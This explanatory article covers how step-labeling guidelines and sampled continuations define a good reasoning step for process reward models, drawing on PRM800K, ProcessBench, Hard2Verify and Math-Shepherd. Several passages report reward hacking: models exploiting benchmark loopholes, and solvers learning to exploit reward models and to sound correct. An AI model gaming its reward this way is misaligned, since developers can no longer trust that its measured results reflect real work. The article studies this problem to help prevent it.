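# How step-labeling guidelines for process reward data define a good reasoning step

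## Step labels, the models trained on them, and three meanings of a good step

Language models work through mathematics and science problems by writing out their reasoning before they give an answer. A developer who wants to improve that reasoning can grade only the final answer or grade each step. To grade the steps, people or other models label each one according to written guidelines. A *process reward model* is trained on many of these labels to score the steps of new solutions. Developers can then use its scores to pick out good solutions or to help train the model that writes them. The reward model learns to favor whatever the guidelines count as a good step, and published work differs on what that is.

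### Cutting, labeling and training

A *step* is one unit of a solution, usually a line or short paragraph, that receives its own label. For example, a correct solution to "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3?" might have four steps: (1) there are 50 multiples of 2; (2) there are 33 multiples of 3; (3) the 16 multiples of 6 are counted in both groups; (4) so the total is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

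Layout mostly determines where one step ends and the next begins. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study behind much of the later work, trained the model that wrote its solutions to put each step on a new line so that a program could easily separate them. Its *labelers*, the people who grade steps by following written instructions, marked each line positive, negative or neutral, where neutral means that the step is correct but adds little. These labels make up PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 step grades. An earlier DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), asked labelers to mark only the first major mistake in each solution. All steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the step containing it and all later steps counted as incorrect.

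Most of the labeling for PRM800K also stopped at the first error, which saves labor. Another reason to stop there, given by Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, is that once a solution contains an error, it may be unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct. But Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that current models can notice a mistake and fix it in a later step, and labels that end at the first error don't record the repair.

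The reward model itself usually starts out as an ordinary language model. It reads the problem and the solution up to the end of some step, and outputs a probability *r* that the step is good. Write *y* = 1 if the labeler called the step good and *y* = 0 if not. The penalty for that step is

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)],

and training adjusts the model to make the total penalty over all labeled steps small. Suppose the model gives a step *r* = 0.9. If the label is good, the penalty is about 0.11; if the label is bad, it is about 2.30. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents this as the common form for two-valued labels. With three grades the model outputs a probability for each. Nothing in the formula fixes what "good" means. The labels do that, and the same training procedure will fit labels of any kind.

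An *outcome reward model* learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right. Developers usually apply that label to every token of the solution (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a solution to the counting problem ends in the wrong answer, 83, even its correct line "there are 50 multiples of 2" is marked bad. Mistakes are marked good if the solution still reaches the correct answer, 67. Where a program can check the answer, this method doesn't require anyone to read the solution, but the model has to learn which step caused a wrong answer without being told.

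According to Uesato and colleagues, a solver that maximizes the outcome model's score chooses the step from which a right answer looks most probable, while one that maximizes the process model's score chooses the step most likely to leave the solution correct so far. In their experiments, the two kinds of model differed less than this suggests. On grade-school word problems, the scores of outcome-trained models agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels they were trained on. This effect may be specific to that dataset, where it is hard to reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

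### Choosing among solutions, and training on the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N selection*. A language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. A process reward model scores each step, so its step scores have to be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Step scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 give a product of about 0.51, whereas taking the minimum gives 0.6. The product also falls as solutions get longer, so twenty steps scored 0.97 each give only 0.54.

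With this method, the process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. On new questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where it chose among 100 attempts at each question, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on quite different solutions, so their scores don't isolate the effect of step labels. A smaller experiment controlled for this by training small models on the same solutions and varying only the type of label, which the large process reward model supplied in place of human labelers. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

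Uesato and colleagues had found a much smaller advantage for process reward models. Their final-answer error was 14.1% when a process reward model selected the solution and 14.8% when an outcome reward model did. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale, which is plausible because Uesato's team at DeepMind had fewer than 10,000 step labels. According to Lambert, selection by a trained scorer had not become common in openly documented recipes for reasoning models as of 2026.

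The scores can also serve as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, where a model produces attempts and training shifts it toward those that earned more reward. A reward for the final answer comes only at the end, and on a hard problem it may carry no information. Gan and colleagues note that one popular family of methods compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Step scores can still distinguish a solution that went wrong in its last line from one that was wrong from the start. In the version that Uesato and colleagues tried, the solver wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest process score, and continued until it reached an answer or had written 15 steps. The solver then trained on the resulting solutions.

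*Is PRM Necessary?* stresses that DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason well from reinforcement learning without any process reward model, so step rewards are not indispensable. As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to fool but gives little information about the steps, while a process reward model gives more but, as a learned model, can be biased or exploited.

### Reasons for labels that do not depend on success

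If checking answers is easy and works this well, why should step labels measure anything other than progress toward the right answer? The literature gives two main reasons.

A right answer can rest on wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured this as *trace error*, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. A model that began from five worked examples and then trained on final answers alone had a trace error of 12.4%, even with an outcome reward model choosing among its attempts. A model that first imitated human-written solutions and then trained on step rewards had 3.8%. Most of this improvement seems to come from the imitation, since a model that imitated the human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% with the same kind of selection. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as supervision of the process too, because it shows the model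 which steps to write. The figures are also rough. The 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to see the error.

Later models did much worse on harder material. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Mahdavi and colleagues manually reviewed solutions to 455 olympiad problems. When OpenAI's o1 got the final answer right, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and for DeepSeek R1 the figure was zero. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 154 right-answer solutions to difficult physics questions by newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and found a false step in 24 of them. The two results do not establish a trend, because physics questions with a single exact answer are a different test from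 olympiad problems. But the newer result suggests that strong models' faults in right-answer solutions are typically local slips, and that finding them requires reading the steps.

The other reason is that a system trained only on results can learn to achieve them in ways its developers would not endorse. In *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) give the example of a system that advises a business. Its developers could train it on returns, in which case it learns to favor decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, judges good in foresight. If the system is trained on returns, and raising the measured result is easier than doing the work it stands for, a capable enough optimizer will eventually raise the result without doing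 the work, and the training will reward it. Stuhlmüller and Byun add that many long-range questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, have no outcome to train on. They also concede the main argument for training on outcomes, which is that training a whole system on a metric can almost always improve that metric.

There is some evidence of the problem in current systems. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero, a sibling model given further reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. This comparison covers one pair of models under one test protocol, so it is suggestive at most.

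Step labels don't remove the problem by themselves either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a process reward model that gives high scores to plausible-looking steps will teach a solver to sound correct. Gadetsky and colleagues saw something similar when they used a process reward model trained on ground-truth labels as the reward, and the solver quickly learned to exploit it. Better labels can't fully prevent this, because the reward model only approximates them, but they do determine what it is trained to approximate. If a step label is itself a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, then a wrong step that happens to lead to the right answer gets a high grade, and so does a trick that reliably produces the desired result. Both reasons for grading steps would then be lost, no matter how many steps the labelers read.

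### Three standards and five test steps

Three standards for a good step are in use. Under *local validity*, a step is good if what it states is true and follows from what came before. Under *expert reasonableness*, a step is good if a competent person might sensibly take it, given what they know at that point. Under *success likelihood*, a step is good if the solution will probably reach the right answer from there.

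The term "process supervision" covers all three meanings of a good step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context, which is local validity. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given the solution so far. Lightman and colleagues asked for steps that are "correct and reasonable", which combines local validity with something like expert reasonableness. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mixes the meanings in a single phrase, saying that step scores predict "correctness, plausibility, or progress".

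On an easy step the choice of standard makes no difference, which may be why the looseness has lasted. It shows on awkward steps, and the counting problem supplies some. Suppose that each of these five turns up in an attempted solution:

- (A) "There are 50 multiples of 2."
- (B) "100 is even." This is true and idle.
- (C) "There are 34 multiples of 3 and 17 of 6." Both counts are one too high, and the errors cancel: 50 + 34 − 17 = 67.
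- (D) "The total is 50 + 33 = 83." This counts the multiples of 6 twice, but a later step may still subtract 16.
- (E) "A third of the numbers in each run of six are divisible by neither, so try a third of 100." This is a sensible attempt. It gives 33.3, which cannot be a count, and the solver has to revise it to 33 before subtracting from 100.

| Step | Local validity | Expert reasonableness | Success likelihood |
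|---|---|---|---|
| A. 50 multiples of 2 | Good | Good | Good |
| B. 100 is even | Good | Weak | Good |
| C. 34 and 17 | Bad | Bad | Good |
| D. Total is 83 | Bad | Bad | Good if a later step repairs it |
| E. Try a third of 100 | Bad if read as a claim | Good | Good if the solver revises it |

Only step A gets the same grade in every column. The grade in the last column also depends on which solver finishes the solution. The same step can get a low grade if a weak solver stops at 83 and a high grade if a strong one goes back and subtracts the 16.

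## Local validity: the step is true and follows from what came before

Under local validity, a step's grade does not depend on who finishes the solution. Write *q* for the problem and *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ for the steps. The label for step *k* is

V(*s*ₖ | *q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ₋₁),

which equals 1 if the step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 if not. Later steps and the final answer don't appear in the formula. If two solutions share their first four steps, those steps must get the same labels even if one solution ends at 67 and the other at 83. Reading on may alert a labeler to a mistake that was already there, but it can't turn a good step into a bad one.

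Yeadon and colleagues applied this restriction literally in one of their tests on physics solutions. A model grader judged each step before seeing the next. False alarms add up with this method. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of good steps will flag at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

Being true and following from earlier steps are separate conditions. In the counting problem, "67 is prime, so the total is 67" gives the correct total, but that total doesn't follow from anything. If an earlier line says that there are 34 multiples of 3, then "the two counts add up to 50 + 34 = 84" follows from it but is false. Most disputes about this standard concern steps that meet only one of the conditions.

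### What the labelers had to check

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well models find errors in difficult proofs, gives unusually detailed instructions for grading steps this way. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Fifty-two labelers, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, graded the 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong. The average solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review.

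A correct step had to be computationally valid, with no errors in arithmetic or in the value of a known function. It also had to be logically valid, meaning the labeler could deduce every conclusion in it from the problem and "previous correct steps". A step that followed only from an incorrect one therefore did not qualify.

When a step cited a theorem or an earlier result, the labeler had to check that the problem satisfied all the result's assumptions and that the step described and applied the result's conclusion properly. For example, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must cross zero. A step fails the first check if it applies the theorem to a function with a jump, and the second if it concludes that the function crosses zero exactly once, since the theorem guarantees only at least one crossing.

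Proofs often omit details, as in "Case 2 follows by a similar argument". The instructions call this "hand-wavy" and tell labelers to verify that the earlier argument applies to the new case. Under this wording, the step seems to pass if the argument applies, even though the reader has to fill in the details.

Some of the labelers' comments were stricter than that. In a proof for a problem shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly certain sequences spread out. The labeler found a missing case, and also objected that the proof didn't state the estimate it used or its choice of *n*. The second objection is about missing text, so it would hold even if the theorem applied. In Pandit and colleagues' description of the benchmark, a claim gets no credit if its basis lacks sufficient justification,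 but the instructions don't specify how much is sufficient.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, gave their labelers a shorter list. This benchmark, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The list has four types of error:

- mathematical: wrong calculations, algebra or use of formulas;
- logical: invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions;
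- conceptual: misunderstanding or misapplying a concept;
- completeness: missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect the solution's validity.

The list was not exhaustive. Labelers could rely on their own expertise, and they didn't have to record which type of error they had found.

The Hard2Verify and ProcessBench instructions largely overlap, but they treat omissions differently. Suppose a solution divides an equation by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0, then deals with *x* = 0 separately two steps later. The division was unjustified when the solver wrote it, so it fails under the Hard2Verify rules. Under the ProcessBench wording, a labeler who reads on could decide that the omission did not affect the solution's validity and accept the step. The label would then depend on later steps, which is inconsistent with the definition of local validity.

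Checking only the final answer misses errors that ProcessBench's labelers found, especially on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, labelers found an error in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest source. The solutions came from open models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates probably don't carry over to current models.

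### Grading the steps after an error

Neither set of error types settles how to grade the steps after a mistake. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solver who finds *x* = 2 when *x* is really 3, then does faultless algebra with the 2. Three rules are in use, and they give different labels to this derivation:

1. There are 50 multiples of 2.
2. There are 34 multiples of 3. (There are really 33.)
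3. The two counts add up to 50 + 34 = 84.
4. Both counts include the 16 multiples of 6.
5. So the total is 84 − 16 = 68.

| Step | Stop at the first error | Mark what derives from an error wrong | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 50 multiples of 2 | Good | Good | Good |
| 2. 34 multiples of 3 | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 3. Sum is 84 | No label | Bad | Good |
| 4. 16 multiples of 6 | No label | Good | Good |
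| 5. Total is 68 | No label | Bad | Good |

ProcessBench, like most of PRM800K, stops at the first error. The task is to output the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. For this derivation the output is 1. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the same choice for problems in Boolean logic. In its example, one step drops a pair of parentheses, and later steps correctly evaluate the altered expression. The dataset keeps the faulty step and discards everything after it. This avoids having to decide how to label steps that correctly follow from an error, but it also discards lines like step 4, which is true and doesn't depend on the mistake.

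Pandit and colleagues' labelers marked a step wrong if it relied in any way on an earlier error. In the instructions' example, a solver writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The second step is wrong even though the addition is correct. This strictness is modeled on competition marking, where only an entirely correct solution gets full points. Labelers have to trace which steps depend on which, because a later step that doesn't rely on the error can still be correct. Uesato and colleagues' simpler rule would mark that step wrong too, because it rejects everything after the first major mistake.

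Under *error carried forward*, exam markers give credit for correct working from a wrong intermediate value. Only step 2 loses credit, so the last step passes even though its answer is wrong. A developer who scores each solution by its last step alone could therefore end up choosing the wrong answer, 68. Taking the product or minimum of the step scores avoids this, because the low score for step 2 keeps the result low.

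Error carried forward requires a step to follow from earlier steps but not to be true. The Hard2Verify rule requires both, and also requires the earlier steps it relies on to be true. If step 4 had given 17 multiples of 6, the last step would read 84 − 17 = 67. That is true and follows from the lines above it, but labelers would still mark it wrong because those lines are false. This seems right if the purpose is to check an argument, since two errors that happen to cancel give no reason to believe the result.

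With a third label, a developer can collect labels once and choose between the two rules later. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) first identifies each step's *premises*, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. It then labels a step a *native error* if the step itself is faulty, and an *accumulation error* if the step is sound in itself but has a wrong premise. In the derivation above, step 2 is a native error, steps 3 and 5 are accumulation errors, and steps 1 and 4 are correct. Counting accumulation errors as bad reproduces the Hard2Verify labels, and counting them as good reproduces the error-carried-forward labels.

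Mukherjee and colleagues found that judging steps on their premises also raised model graders' accuracy in identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, do something similar with whole proofs. A model rewrites the proof as modules that each state their premises, conclusion and argument. A grader then checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. On Hard2Verify, after eight runs, this method found around 90% of the wrong steps, about as many as a grader that read the whole proof, with 28% fewer false flags per proof. A final stage converted the findings into labels for the original steps, so a method can check inferences in isolation and still produce strict labels.

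*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule close to Hard2Verify's for reasoning about sound recordings. A later step is wrong if it introduces a new error, adopts an earlier error as a factual premise, or "actively reinforces" a mistaken line of reasoning. The last condition is looser than the others. A labeler could mark step 4 wrong, even though it is true, because it reinforces the reasoning that leads to 68. The grade would then depend on where the solution is heading.

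### Solutions that repair themselves

Suppose the solver notices the mistake and continues, "6. But 34 × 3 = 102, which is over 100. There are 33 multiples of 3, so the total is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67." This step is locally valid because it is true and follows from the problem and steps 1 and 4, which are sound.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for such solutions. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier error without correcting it or trying a new approach is wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the error or begins a new, error-free approach is right. The paper's worked example asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 of 11, the solver divides the wrong way round and gets 0.625 for a runner whose speed is 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. In steps 6 and 7, the solver ranks the runners using the wrong figure.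 In step 8, the solver checks the figure by repeating the same division and declares it correct. In step 9, the solver notices the mistake and redoes the ranking. OpenAI's o1, used as the grader, marked steps 5 to 8 wrong and all the others right.

The grader's prompt also departs from local validity when scoring the last step, which gets 1 if its answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning in that step. Yang and colleagues also rank whole solutions by the score of the last step, so the only label they tie directly to the outcome affects the ranking.

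The labels beyond the first error appear to help a little. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on all their labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. When each model chose among 64 attempts per problem, the one trained on all the labels reached 79.2% accuracy against 78.0% on a sample of MATH problems, and 23.3% against 20.0% on a 2024 competition. The second gap is one problem in 30. When they added solutions to the truncated dataset until it had as many labels as the full one, the difference on MATH disappeared.

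Yeadon and colleagues asked their labelers to mark the earliest false statement, even if the solver later corrected it. Of the 24 right-answer solutions in which they found an error, eight had the error in an abandoned attempt or corrected it before the end. Yeadon and colleagues agree with Yang and colleagues about individual steps, since step 2 above is false and step 6 is sound under either approach. The two groups differ over whether a solution containing both steps is good, which a step-level definition does not settle.

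### Plans, idle remarks and missing cases

Some steps only state a plan, such as "count the multiples of 2 and of 3, then correct for overlap", and a plan is neither true nor false. Labelers who look for errors will pass this step. They will also pass "test all 100 numbers one by one", and even a plan that leads nowhere. But a plan can contain a false claim, such as "it is enough to add the two counts", and a labeler can mark that wrong before the solution reaches the wrong answer, 83.

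The rules in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study extend this to exploration. A solver may propose an approach, test it and abandon it without committing an error, but any false statement in the process is still an error. For example, "try a third of 100" is acceptable as a proposal, but "there are 33.3 such numbers" is an error. The rules also accept true but irrelevant statements and mark false ones wrong even when nothing depends on them.

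Other labeling schemes record useless steps separately from incorrect ones. For the benchmark in *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert faults into correct solutions. They put redundant and circular steps under "simplicity" rather than "soundness", and acknowledge that redundancy doesn't affect correctness. The best process reward model they tested scored 73.9 on soundness but only 54.6 on simplicity, so a model that is fairly good at finding false steps may still be poor at finding useless ones. People scored 84.3 and 81.0, so they can evidently spot useless steps when asked to.

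A step that uses the conclusion to prove itself is invalid, because nothing earlier supports that conclusion. Restating something already proved is redundant but still valid, so a labeler who marks both as "circular" will mix a logical fault with a stylistic one.

Omissions are harder to label because there may be no false line to mark. If a proof covers only some of the cases it needs, every step before the last can be true. Pandit and colleagues told labelers to mark the last step wrong when the main argument misses a case, and to mark the step that states an intermediate result when the gap is there. This fits the definition well, because the mistake is in the first line that goes beyond what the earlier steps support. It also means the label depends on how the solution is worded. In the counting problem, "50 + 33 = 83" is true as arithmetic, and the first error is "so the total is 83".

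Missing cases are easy to overlook, as the instructions' own example shows. A proof about all real numbers splits them into positives and negatives, then treats only the integers among the positives. The labeler is supposed to reject the conclusion of the positive case. The split also leaves out zero, which the instructions don't mention, so the conclusion of the whole proof would fail too.

### How much justification is enough

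A guideline has to limit how large a gap a step can leave for the reader to fill, and someone has to judge where to set that limit. If the guideline required only that each step follow from what came before, any provable mathematical statement would qualify, because it follows from the problem once the reader fills in the missing reasoning. "The answer is 67", offered as a complete solution, would be locally valid, and so would a one-line statement of any theorem.

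Guidelines differ on whether a true but unsupported step is an error. In physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues counted an omitted derivation or a plausible unsupported claim as an error only if it was false. Hard2Verify counted an "unfounded logical leap" in an olympiad proof as an error. Each rule suits its purpose, since Yeadon and colleagues were looking for false statements and Hard2Verify was marking proofs.

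Barkallah and colleagues make the choice of strictness explicit. Their module checker may raise minor objections, including typos and harmless ambiguities. A second model, the calibrator, receives a written description of how strict to be and decides which objections count. Results on Hard2Verify were worse without the calibrator. This suggests that finding a gap is a separate task from deciding whether it matters, which depends on what the reader wants from the proof.

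So "sufficiently justified" is partly a judgment of expert taste. The labeler judges whether a competent reader could fill the gap, which differs from expert reasonableness, or whether a competent solver would take the step. For example, "Try a third of 100" may be sensible with no justification, while "100 is even" needs none but is hardly worth writing. Neither judgment requires predicting the final answer. A labeler who knows a claim is true may still accept the argument for it too easily.

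### Valid steps that differ in value

A label for local validity cannot rank one valid step above another. At the start of the counting problem, "there are 50 multiples of 2" and "100 is even" both get a 1, though only the first makes progress. A trained reward model will score them slightly differently, but the difference reflects its confidence that each is valid. It may well score "100 is even" higher, because that step is harder to get wrong. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate at every step could then favor safe statements over useful ones.

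The usual reply is that this label isn't meant to rank steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) treats validity and utility as criteria with different objectives, so a step can meet one and fail the other. The labeling scheme in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) records whether a step is relevant to the answer before labelers judge whether it is correct. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) has a model grader score whether the step is valid on its own, consistent with what came before, and an efficient next move. The step "100 is even" would presumably score 1 for validity, 1 for consistency and 0 for efficiency.

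This reply is convincing when the task is to check a finished solution, because there is no next step to choose. In a search, though, the developer has to choose among valid steps and needs some other label to do it. Pandit and colleagues make the opposite complaint about existing process reward models, which they say measure only whether a step could lead to a right answer and not whether it is correct.

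## Success likelihood measured by sampling continuations

A developer can label steps by success likelihood without anyone reading the solutions, using only problems with known answers and a language model that can attempt them. The method comes from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which defines the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". Wang and colleagues took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique in game-playing programs that rates a move by playing out many games from it.

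### From continuations to labels

To label step *k*, a program cuts the solution off after that step. It gives the problem and the steps so far to a language model, the *completer*, which writes N different endings. The program then compares each ending's final answer with the known one. If *c* of the N answers are right, there are two ways to turn the count into a label:

- the *soft label* is the share that are right, *c*/N;
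- the *hard label* is 1 (good) if at least one is right and 0 (bad) if none is.

Suppose the step is "the total is 50 + 33 = 83" from the counting problem, and N is 8. Three endings subtract the 16 multiples of 6 and reach 67, and the other five stop at 83. The program gives the step a soft label of 3/8, or 0.375, and a hard label of good, without checking whether the total is 83.

Wang and colleagues had two small models each write 15 solutions to every training problem, then used a completer with 7 billion parameters to sample eight endings from each step (N = 8). This gave them labels for about 440,000 solutions. The method is much cheaper than paying people to label the steps, but it uses a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution needs 80 endings, as Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN*.

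Reinforcement learning with a process reward model trained on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems, compared with 81.8% using an outcome reward model. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the outcome model. Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on hard labels because these were simpler to implement, and found that soft labels did not substantially change its performance.

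They also graded 160 steps from grade-school solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels matched the hand grades 86% of the time. As N increased, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels got closer to the hand grades.

### Value and progress

A soft label estimates the *value* of a position, which is the probability *p*ₖ that a particular completer reaches the right answer when given the problem and the first *k* steps. Before the first step, the value is *p*₀, the completer's ordinary success rate on the problem. After the last step, the value is 1 or 0 because the solution already contains its answer.

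Value depends on everything written so far, so an idle step can have a high one. If a completer solves the counting problem 90% of the time, "100 is even" will have a value of about 0.9 too. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should instead be its *progress*, the change in value that the step causes:

progress of step *k* = *p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁.

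By this measure "100 is even" scores about 0. The difference between value and progress matters when a search chooses between steps in different unfinished solutions. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.50 and another raises it from 0.25 to 0.45. A search that ranks by value keeps the first step because 0.50 is higher than 0.45, even though only the second step helped. Ranking by progress keeps the second. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of the progress to the value, because the search should also take into account how promising a position is.

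The progress of all the steps in a solution adds up to *p*ₙ − *p*₀, the final result minus the starting chance, because the intermediate values cancel. Progress therefore divides the credit for the final answer among the steps. A false step scores badly only if it makes the completer more likely to fail.

The measurement also requires choosing a completer. Setlur and colleagues advise against using the solver, the model that the developer wants to improve, because in reinforcement learning, rewarding a solver for progress measured on its own continuations leads to the same updates as rewarding only its final answers. A very strong or very weak completer doesn't help much either. The strong one succeeds after good and bad steps alike and the weak one fails after both, so measured progress is close to zero at every step. A useful completer succeeds after the solver's good steps and fails after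 its bad ones, and it can be weaker than the solver.

### How often hard labels are wrong

A step gets a bad hard label if all N endings sampled from it fail, and a good one otherwise. If each ending succeeds independently with probability *p*, the step gets a bad label with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If a step is labeled good when at least one of eight sampled continuations reaches the correct answer, both kinds of labeling error can be common. A wrong step from which the completer still reaches the correct answer 10% of the time is labeled good with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A sound step on a hard problem that the completer then solves only 5% of the time is labeled bad with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

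Changing the number of endings reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other:

| Endings sampled | Wrong step (10% success) gets a good label | Sound step (5% success) gets a bad label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 64 | Over 99% | 4% |

Soft labels don't solve this. With unlimited sampling, they would settle at 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the sound one, so the wrong step would rank higher. The table also suggests why Wang and colleagues' hard labels got worse as they sampled more. On grade-school problems, a good completer rarely fails from a sound step, so extra endings mostly give wrong steps more chances to be labeled good. Wang and colleagues also attribute the decline to steps wrongly labeled good.

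A stricter rule could require two successes out of eight. The wrong step would then get a good label only 19% of the time, but the sound one would get a bad label 94% of the time. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, tested thresholds like this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Raising the threshold made their reward models worse both at choosing solutions and at finding errors. They recommend labeling a step good if any continuation succeeds, which suggests that bad labels on sound steps harmed the models more than good labels on wrong ones.

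Still, a "good" label based on very few successful continuations is weak evidence that the step is correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with such labels affect training much like wrong steps mislabeled as good, because the few successes tend to be incidental, such as when a continuation later corrects the error. Both results can hold if such steps are best left out of the training data.

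### The label depends on the completer

The 10% and 5% above depend on the completer as well as the step. If a stronger model recovers from the same wrong step 60% of the time, sampling eight endings will get the step a good label 99.9% of the time. Whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues from it, and Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the label's dependence on the completer their main objection in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*.

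To measure the problem, they used seven Qwen2.5 completers to produce hard labels for steps that people had graded for PRM800K. The labels agreed with the human grades only 61% to 67% of the time, well below the 86% that Wang and colleagues found on easier problems. Larger completers were no more accurate. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached about 66%, and a 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63%.

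To see whether sampled labels tend to place errors too early or too late, Ding and colleagues sampled endings for ProcessBench solutions and compared the first step from which no ending succeeded with the first error that human labelers had marked. Most of the labels that placed the error too early were on problems the completer rarely solved. Late placements probably occurred because the completer had corrected the mistake, and for a relatively strong Qwen mathematics model, they were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

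Models trained to reason at length often repair their mistakes. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 solutions and arguments depended on one another. In the reasoning models studied, which included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, most wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per solution and a finished answer 6 times. A developer who uses such a model as the completer should expect many wrong steps to get good labels, because the model will often fix or abandon them.

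### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared sampled labels with labels from a model grader and from humans. They labeled one set of 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling continuations and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge each step, and trained a process reward model on each version. They trained a third model on the human labels in PRM800K, about 264,000 samples after they removed overlaps with the test problems, and a fourth on the published Math-Shepherd data.

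In the first test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and each reward model selected the solution with the highest product of step scores. The second test was finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the model locates the first error in a faulty solution, and how often it accepts a flawless one. F1 is therefore low if either accuracy is low.

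| Source of labels | Training samples | Accuracy choosing among eight (%) | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model grader, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The Qwen team's sampled labels gave the best selection, but were only one percentage point ahead of human labels. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all four models. Human labels were 16.4 points better for finding errors, with less than a third as much data.

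PRM800K also differs in its solutions, which came from another model and covered only MATH problems, so the 16-point gap can't be attributed entirely to who did the labeling. Sampling and the model grader labeled identical solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels. Switching from sampling to the grader raised F1 from 40.1 to 46.5 and lowered selection accuracy by 0.6 points.

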